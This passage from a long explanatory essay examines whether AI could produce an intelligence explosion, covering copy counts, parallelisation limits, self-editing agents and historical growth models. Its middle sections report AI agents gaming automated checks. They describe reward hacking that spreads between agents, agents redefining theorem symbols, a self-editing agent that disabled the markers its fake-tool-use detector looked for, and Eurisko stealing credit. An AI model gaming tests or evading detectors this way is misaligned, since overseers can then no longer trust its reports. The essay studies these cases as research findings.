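| Human thinking at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combines its two methods to estimate a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach compares the chips' computing speed with a human brain's. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same hardware supports only about 100,000 workers.

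These figures describe capacity and don't show that today's models can do a researcher's job. The 500,000 tokens also include what the models wrote in failed attempts. Most importantly, Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's. If they needed ten times as much computation per token and ten times as many tokens per day of work, the 20 million would become 200,000, which is still far more researchers than any AI company employs. At the price Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, $10 per million output tokens, a day's 500,000 tokens cost $5. A hundredfold increase would make that $500 a day, which could still be less than a top human researcher costs.

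The company would also have to stop serving its customers, because it uses those chips to serve them. If the hardware allowed it, the company could instead run only 2 million copies, each at ten times human speed.

### When more workers stop helping

Sotala cites a formula by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl for how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. If a fraction f of the job can run in parallel and n processors share that part, then

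speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for tasks that are poor substitutes, but serial steps, which must wait for one another, replace the tasks that only people can do. If serial steps make up 5% of a research project, the project can go at most twenty times faster.

| Workers | 1% serial work | 5% serial work | 20% serial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
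| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 20 million | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If 5% of the work is serial, adding 20 million workers to the first thousand provides almost no further speedup. Running every copy ten times faster would raise the maximum speedup over a single original worker from 20 times to 200 times, but only if the serial steps consist of thinking rather than waiting for a model to train.

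Sotala also gives the standard reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the same one faster. If the serial part stays the same size while the parallel part grows, a thousand workers can do about 950 times as much in the time that one worker needs for the original job. This helps research that tries many separate ideas more than research in which each discovery depends on the one before.

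The supply of chips also limits research, because researchers need them for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025. Subtracting those that run models leaves about 620,000 for training and experiments. If 20 million researchers shared these equally, each would get one chip for about 45 minutes a day, whereas a staff of 3,000 people would have about 200 chips each. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economic formula to show that, under one assumption about how much research depends on chips, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

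Communication also takes up a growing share of the work as a team grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Fred Brooks's observation that the effort of keeping a team informed rises with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, a thousand form almost 500,000, and twenty million copies would form 200 trillion. If every pair exchanged one token a day, the copies would need twenty times OpenAI's entire output, as estimated by Chan and colleagues. An owner would organise the copies into teams with managers, as large companies do, but then some discoveries would arrive late or never reach the people or copies who need them.

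Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion have mostly neglected the limits on doing research in parallel. Growth models usually account for duplicated work with a constant, λ, which implies that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), his summary of a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

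Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at once. This technology includes anything that helps divide work and put the results back together, such as a simulator that tests many factory designs side by side. Suppose, using an invented number, that a company's tools can coordinate 100,000 researchers. If it ran 20 million copies, the other 19.9 million would add nothing until someone improved the tools, and improving them is itself a research problem with the same kind of limits.

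The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep pace with the workforce, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology it is working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it indefinitely. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion. He expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same records without years of training. But he regards this as a large one-time gain, and almost nobody has measured how fast the limit rises afterwards.

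A company could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Trammell gives the example of a model with ten trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, which could take 2 to the power of ten trillion different forms. With today's technology, storing them all would take up so much space that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to choose which experiments to run.

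### Copies that make the same mistakes

Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from adding copies even if each copy had its own ideas. But copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with Einstein about it.

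Suppose a copy answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote among 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy, if they all made the same mistakes.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because the random choice of tokens gives them some variety. For numerical estimates, statisticians can calculate what partial agreement costs. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n copies is as good as averaging

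n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This turns out to be Amdahl's formula again, with the correlation in place of the serial share, so the table above applies here too. With a correlation of just 0.05, the average of 20 million copies is no more accurate than the average of 20 independent researchers.

Thinking alike does much less harm when the copies have different jobs, such as testing different pieces of software, as long as each copy is good at its job. It is a serious problem if the copies also check one another's work, because they will tend to miss mistakes that come from their shared blind spots.

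### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies that work together can also pick up one another's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code specially to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

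When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In the main team experiment, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. All the agents ran on the same model weights, so training alone can't explain the difference.

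Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that could see those cheats also cheated. An accepted cheat seems to act partly as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works when every honest solution has failed.

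Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and instructed one agent in each network to cheat. In the first round after that, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But the habit did not always last. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

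The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a smaller test with a similar result, Mawer (2026, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed the cheat either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

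Copying makes a model's character matter more, whether that character is good or bad. If developers train one model to be reliably honest, every copy will have the same training. But 84 honest answers can't rule out a model that cheats once in 10,000 times. At that rate, 20 million copies would produce about 2,000 cheats on each task they all attempted, and a single cheat was enough to start the spread in Vaid's networks.

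The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical theorems. One discovered by itself that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the system saved it in a shared library where other agents looked for good techniques. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The spread of such tricks is hard to prevent by keeping agents apart, because the same library lets them build on one another's discoveries.

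### Groups that are cleverer than their members

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, March 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue, by contrast, that groups of agents can become more intelligent. If they are right, counting copies and subtracting the losses from duplication could underestimate what a large population of agents can do.

Human history gives this view some support. Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that building AI takes a civilisation rather than an individual. But if knowledge and specialisation account for so much of what people achieve, millions of agents with their own specialists and libraries might achieve things no single copy could. Vaid's experiments also offer some evidence that agents can correct one another. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected.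 That number was 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning. The warnings worked much less well once the shared record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents in that experiment still cheated.

A group gains most from members who differ. Trammell accepts that copies are now much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He expects it to be temporary, because a neural network is far easier to change than a brain, and developers could train copies to think in different ways. That would give up some of the benefits of copying. Averaging the copies' weights to combine what they learn becomes harder the more those weights differ, and the company would have more separate versions to train and check.

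Trammell suggests a fairly simple experiment to find out how much more large teams of agents accomplish. Researchers would give increasingly large teams the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each team's progress over a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

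## Programs that rewrite their own code

Copying a model allows more work to be done at once, but no copy is better than the original. Improvement has to come from the model's ability to improve itself. The most literal form of this is Yudkowsky's seed AI, a program that edits its own source code. Researchers have been trying to build such programs since the early decades of AI.

An agent built on a language model can be improved by changing its weights, the program around them, often called a scaffold, or the training process that produced them. The weights hold most of the agent's skill. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and determines what happens when an attempt fails. The training process consists of code and data. An agent can edit its scaffold like any other software and test the result the same day. A better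 training process helps only once someone trains a model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

Yampolskiy also distinguishes degrees of self-improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, which changes them without making them better at anything. Other programs improve at a task by tuning their own settings. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to get better at improving itself. A program that speeds up other programs can improve itself without meeting this requirement. Run on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second time, and no faster after a few more rounds. Each new version runs faster but uses the same methods to speed up code, so it soon runs out of improvements to make.

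### Eurisko and the bootstrap fallacy

The best-known early attempts were two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, from the 1970s, started with simple mathematical ideas and made new ones by altering the definitions of old ones. Its successor, Eurisko, could also alter its heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose which ideas to pursue. Better heuristics could therefore help it find even better ones, which is a simple form of recursive self-improvement.

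Eurisko scored its own heuristics, and Lenat monitored the results. He found that one new heuristic had received a near-maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

Both programs worked well at first and then stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers them the closest early AI came to the open-ended learning researchers wanted, and attributes the stall to the difficulty of searching. Every discovery gives a program more material to combine, so the number of possible next steps grows much faster than the number of good ones. A program with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs, while one with 1,000 ideas can form 499,500. Unless the program also gets better at telling which pairs are promising, each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

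After many such failures, some researchers began to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that every self-improving program up to 2007 had stalled, but did not think that all such programs must. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and it did not stop at single-celled life. Hall considered the scientific community an even better counterexample. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways and die, but science as a whole has shown no upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

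Hall concluded that runaway improvement would need many AIs at the level of research scientists, and so would come more slowly than people feared. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the weakest parts of AI. Programming has instead become one of the things language models do best, and every recent system described below depends on that ability.

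### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 showed how mathematical statements could refer to themselves.

The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the environment, and the machine's own starting code, including the searcher itself. The designer also supplies a utility function, u, which measures how much reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces possible rewrites together with attempted proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

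u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

This condition is strict because it takes into account any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the machine has 1,000 hours left and has found a rewrite that would earn 10 points an hour but would also delete the proof searcher. Rewriting now would earn 10,000 points. If another ten hours of searching would turn up a rewrite worth 12 points an hour, waiting would earn at least 990 × 12 = 11,880. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the points from waiting, so the inequality is false and a machine with consistent axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this. Any rewrite the machine carries out is at least as good as waiting for a later one, so the machine can't make a small improvement that blocks a bigger one.

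The condition also protects the machine's goals. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better by the old one's standards.

The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved worthwhile, so it would still hold for a Gödel machine that never found a proof and never changed. Gödel's results imply that some true statements have no proof, so the machine must miss some real improvements however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry anyone, because if an improvement can't be proved, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because programmers improve software every day by trying a change and seeing whether it helps, without proving anything.

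Even where proofs exist, finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. The first searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives each a share of the time equal to its starting probability, P. A program that needs f steps to write its proof therefore finishes after the searcher has run for roughly f/P steps. The factor 1/P is the same however hard the problem is, so computer scientists can ignore it when they study how running times grow, but it matters when the search has to run on a real computer. If the proof-writing program is 20 instructions long and each instruction is one of 30, then P is 1 in 30²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 11,000 years to give that program its first step. The machine might speed up its own searcher before then, but it would first need to find a proof that the change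 was worthwhile.

Some changes are fairly easy to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines. The machine needn't work out the size of the gain, only prove that it exceeds what it would lose by switching. Most changes that people make to AI systems are much harder to prove worthwhile. To prove that a language model would write better code with a new search tool, the machine would need axioms from which it could derive how billions of weights would behave on tasks it has not yet been given.

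Yampolskiy mentions a further logical difficulty: by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore can't simply prove that a successor with the same powers of proof will always reason correctly.

### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement to prove that a change is an improvement. Their system rewrites an agent's program, tests the new version on programming problems, and keeps a record of every version that still works. They argue that proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, since a tool that helps one agent may only confuse another.

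The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short Python program with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system could edit the Python program but not the model's weights. It stored every working version in an archive, and each round began with the choice of a parent from that archive, at random but with weighted odds:

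weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's test score as a fraction, and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has not yet explored much. With only three agents in the archive, the odds might be:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
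|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 77% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 15% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7% |

After the system picked a parent, a second model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of the parent's failed attempt at a problem. It proposed one general improvement and wrote it up as a task for a software engineer. The parent then carried out the task on a copy of its own code. The system tested the new agent on ten problems, then on another fifty if it could still edit code. It tested the most promising agents on 140 more. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code properly, and the system discarded them.

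On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in existing software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds, close to the 51% that the best openly available human-designed agent got on the same problems. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same kinds of improvements. The agents learned to view and edit a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one.

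The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, or $275 per new agent. With two agents in progress at a time, each pass through the loop (the generation time) took about eight hours.

### How much of the gain was recursive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed. The Polyglot scores here are from a 50-problem sample, so they differ from the figures above.

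| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system couldn't get better at editing, but it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full run. The 11-point difference is the evidence that self-improvement helped. It may overstate the effect, because the full run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor version, which cost about $10,000. However, the fixed-editor version's gains tapered off early, so spending more on it might not have closed the gap.

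The archive mattered even more. A system that kept only the newest agent barely improved, because one bad edit damaged every later agent. In the full run, two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A system that always built on its best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

None of this shows an explosion, even a small one. For gains to compound in Good's sense, later rounds would have to bring bigger improvements than earlier ones, or take less time. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought any further improvement. A percentage score also makes this somewhat harder to judge, since it can't go above 100.

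The same experiments show how much performance depends on the model's weights, which the system never changed. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 14.2% with OpenAI's o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same program raised this to 32.0%, slightly higher than o3-mini's score after 80 rounds of self-editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 33.3% with the improved program. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the program made a large difference. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original program and 59.5% with the improved one, so it needed better tools to use its extra ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate programs on such tests, but they expect tools and outside memory to stay important for harder work.

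Other systems loosen some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two more. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by all its descendants as well as its own score, which makes sense given the dips in rounds 4 and 56. All of these systems still mainly change the program around a model.

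### An agent that disabled its own test

A system that replaces proof with tests will favour anything that passes the tests. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they gave their system a different goal, to evolve an agent that did not pretend to use tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a list of passed tests, without having run anything.

To detect faked tool use, the agent's program added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using their tools.

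One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting tool results from its output when no tool had run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes in its lineage, but it still faked tool use. Against its instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for. The system had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and the team found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

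This is close to what Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic did some forty years earlier. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied such tricks from one another, but a self-editing system can spread them more directly, because an agent that cheats is likely to become a parent of later agents. A Gödel machine could have the same problem if its designer wrote the wrong utility function. It would prove that a rewrite earned more reward under that function, even if the easiest way to earn it was to disable a detector.

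The main experiment had a similar weakness, because o1 received the private test code when it suggested improvements. An agent could have raised its score by building in the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this. The improvements also carried over to problems the system had never used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, though the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

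### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, modifies other people's programs, including some that help train the model it runs on. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. Two versions of Google's Gemini propose changes, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ones. The system scores and stores each new program, and uses the better ones as starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

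Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains in several parts of Google's computing:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| A matrix calculation used in training Gemini | The calculation became 23% faster, and training time fell by 1% |
| Low-level code for a common step in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
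| An arithmetic circuit in a future AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed |

The second row shows a feedback loop, since a Gemini-powered system made Gemini faster to train, but the effect is small. A calculation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so if this cut total training time by 1%, the calculation must have accounted for only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Cunningham and colleagues reported that software efficiency improves 2.5-fold per year, which is about 1% every four days.

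The saving in human labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a calculation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If those experts spend the time saved on other improvements to Gemini, the effect on the next model could exceed 1%, though nobody has published a measurement of it.

AlphaEvolve depends on an evaluator that can score its ideas automatically. A computer can time a calculation and check its answer in moments, so AlphaEvolve can try a great many ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. It was tested on more than fifty open mathematical problems and improved on the best known answers to about a fifth of them. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It can't be used on questions such as which research project a laboratory should fund, because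 they have no evaluator of this kind.

In an update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind says the system's algorithms run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud, which now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, cites the same 0.7% and 1%. Each of these was a single gain. To show compounding, Google would need a series of gains in which each new Gemini found larger savings than the one before.

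### Automating research on training

AlphaEvolve made an existing training method run faster. AI can also search for better training methods, which might produce a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists minor examples, including AI that in 2016 found better ways to adjust a network's weights, and experiments in 2026 in which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had AI repeatedly test and improve AI systems.

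Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. These examples show that AI can do parts of the work, sometimes very well, but they don't yet show a loop in which the improved model finds the next improvement.

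Developers already use a model's own output to change its weights by rewarding correct solutions. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If 3 succeed, training can strengthen whatever those 3 had in common. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical, so training has no basis for favoring one approach over another. Progress therefore levels off unless the problems get harder as the model improves. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was. Research has no obvious equivalent, though AI research comes closer than most fields because an agent can change a small model's training and measure the effect fairly quickly.

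Self-improvement through changes to a model's weights offers the largest potential gains, but it is also the slowest kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test a new version within a day, whereas a leading company may wait months for a new large model. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but they consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

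### Arguments that self-improvement must stop

In 2015, when no recursively self-improving software existed, Yampolskiy collected a long list of possible limits on it. Some of his arguments would rule it out altogether. One of them, roughly, starts with a program that can't solve a problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was one of the steps by which the original program reached the solution, so the original could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. But this argument counts whatever a program could eventually do as something it can already do. In this sense, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. An employer would care how long the learning takes and what it costs, and the argument doesn't limit either.

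Yampolskiy takes another argument from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, that a program which keeps rewriting itself without outside input gains hardly any information. Anyone could reconstruct its thousandth version from the first version and the number 1,000, which takes only about ten bits to write down. This is correct, but a program can become much more capable while gaining hardly any information in this sense. AlphaGo Zero started with little more than the rules of Go, and almost everything it learned was in some sense already implied by those rules, but it took computation to make that knowledge usable. The Darwin Gödel Machine also receives outside input, because each round of tests gives it new information about which changes help.

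Yampolskiy's practical limits seem more serious. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two. Faults that do no immediate harm are hard to notice, and they may build up over many generations until the program breaks or evaluates its successors incorrectly. An archive of old versions lets the system go back to an earlier one, but this helps only if somebody notices the fault. To become more intelligent, a program also needs a way to test for intelligence above its own level.

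That last problem is less severe where answers are easier to check than to find. A weak program can confirm that a calculation runs faster or that a formal proof is valid, even if it could never have found the speedup or the proof itself. This is true of much of programming and mathematics, but not of choosing research questions or deciding whether a new model is safe. For those tasks, a self-improving system needs people or another AI to judge the results.

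Hall also raised an economic objection. According to Yampolskiy, he thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself, because it could not compete with a specialist as powerful as Intel. The Polyglot result supports him, at least for 2025, since buying a new model produced a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-editing did. But the companies that sell those models now use AI to build them, so these specialists are part of an improvement loop too.

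## Solomonoff's model of ever-faster researchers

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, asked what would happen if AI did the research that makes computers better and then ran on those better computers.

Ord gives the simplest version of the idea in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose a team of AI researchers takes two years to double the speed of computers. The team then moves to the new computers, where it thinks twice as fast and needs only one year for the next doubling. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on. The whole series adds up to a finite time:

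2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computers are four times as fast after three years and 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and they pass every finite speed before the fourth year ends. This is a mathematical singularity, although each step only doubles the speed. The researchers never become cleverer. They speed up only by moving to better hardware, so the model relies much more on substrate independence than on improvements to the mind itself.

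Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that a pure speed-up would look ordinary to the researchers themselves. They would experience every doubling as taking two years. Because they run on the machines they are improving, the machines would never seem to get faster, and the researchers would notice mainly that the outside world was slowing down. They would have to live through infinitely many of their own years to reach a date that is four years away for everyone else.

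### The equations of 1985

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, does not use this series. His model combines faster progress with a growing number of artificial scientists. It begins when a machine can do science about as well as a person, and somebody then spends a steady sum each year on more such machines. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are

dc/dt = R × x

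d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R measures the spending. The first equation means the money buys more scientists as computing gets cheaper. The second means computing gets cheaper faster when there are more scientists. With the human community alone, prices halve every four years, as Solomonoff thought they were at the time. When machines have doubled the community, prices halve every two years.

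The equations combine to give dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1). Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and c goes to infinity in finite time however small the budget is. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) A budget 100 times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

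Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. If someone began spending $10 million a year at that point, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because earlier gains had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

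The chip industry's record since then suggests that Solomonoff was wrong to assume that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. If his second equation were right, the eighteen-fold rise in chipmakers' research effort that Thorstad cites would have cut the doubling time to an eighteenth of what it was, but the doubling time stayed about the same. Solomonoff did add, after finishing the paper, that one large machine might be far more productive than the same amount of computing power divided among many scientists, because its parts could share ideas in full detail instead of through speech. That might make machine researchers more productive at the outset, but it would not stop the remaining ideas from getting harder to find.

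### How much feedback is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find the weakest feedback that still produces a singularity. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) starts by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it has in the chip industry. If computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed follows the curve 1/(T − t) and goes to infinity at time T. If both contribute, speed appears to grow exponentially for a long time but still goes to infinity at a finite time.

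Moravec considered the multiplying assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, as when computers get faster but their number stays fixed, progress is exponential. If both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and the model produces a singularity.

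The usual way to write all these cases is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of the technology, k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the present level feeds back into further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. If p is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast, which is how Solomonoff's equation behaves once c is large. The table starts each case at A = 1 with growth of 10% a year (k = 0.1).

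| p | A after 9 years | A after 90 years | When A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.9 | 10 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 30 | Never |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.5 | 8,100 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 10 billion | Year 100 |
| 2 | 10 | – | Year 10 |

Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, though a distant one if the exponent is only slightly above 1. In the table, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 are less than 5% apart after nine years, which is well within the error of any existing measure of AI progress, but they differ by a factor of more than a million after 90 years.

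### The population formula for 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a singularity to real data concerns people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal Science. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can talk and co-operate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

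N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the divisor approaches zero and N goes to infinity. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model as a power law in which p is about 2. With that exponent, the population's doubling time is always about half the time left before the singularity.

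The formula fit very well, with typical errors of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. By the paper's calculation, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. The table compares the formula's values with United Nations population estimates.

| Middle of year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
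| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

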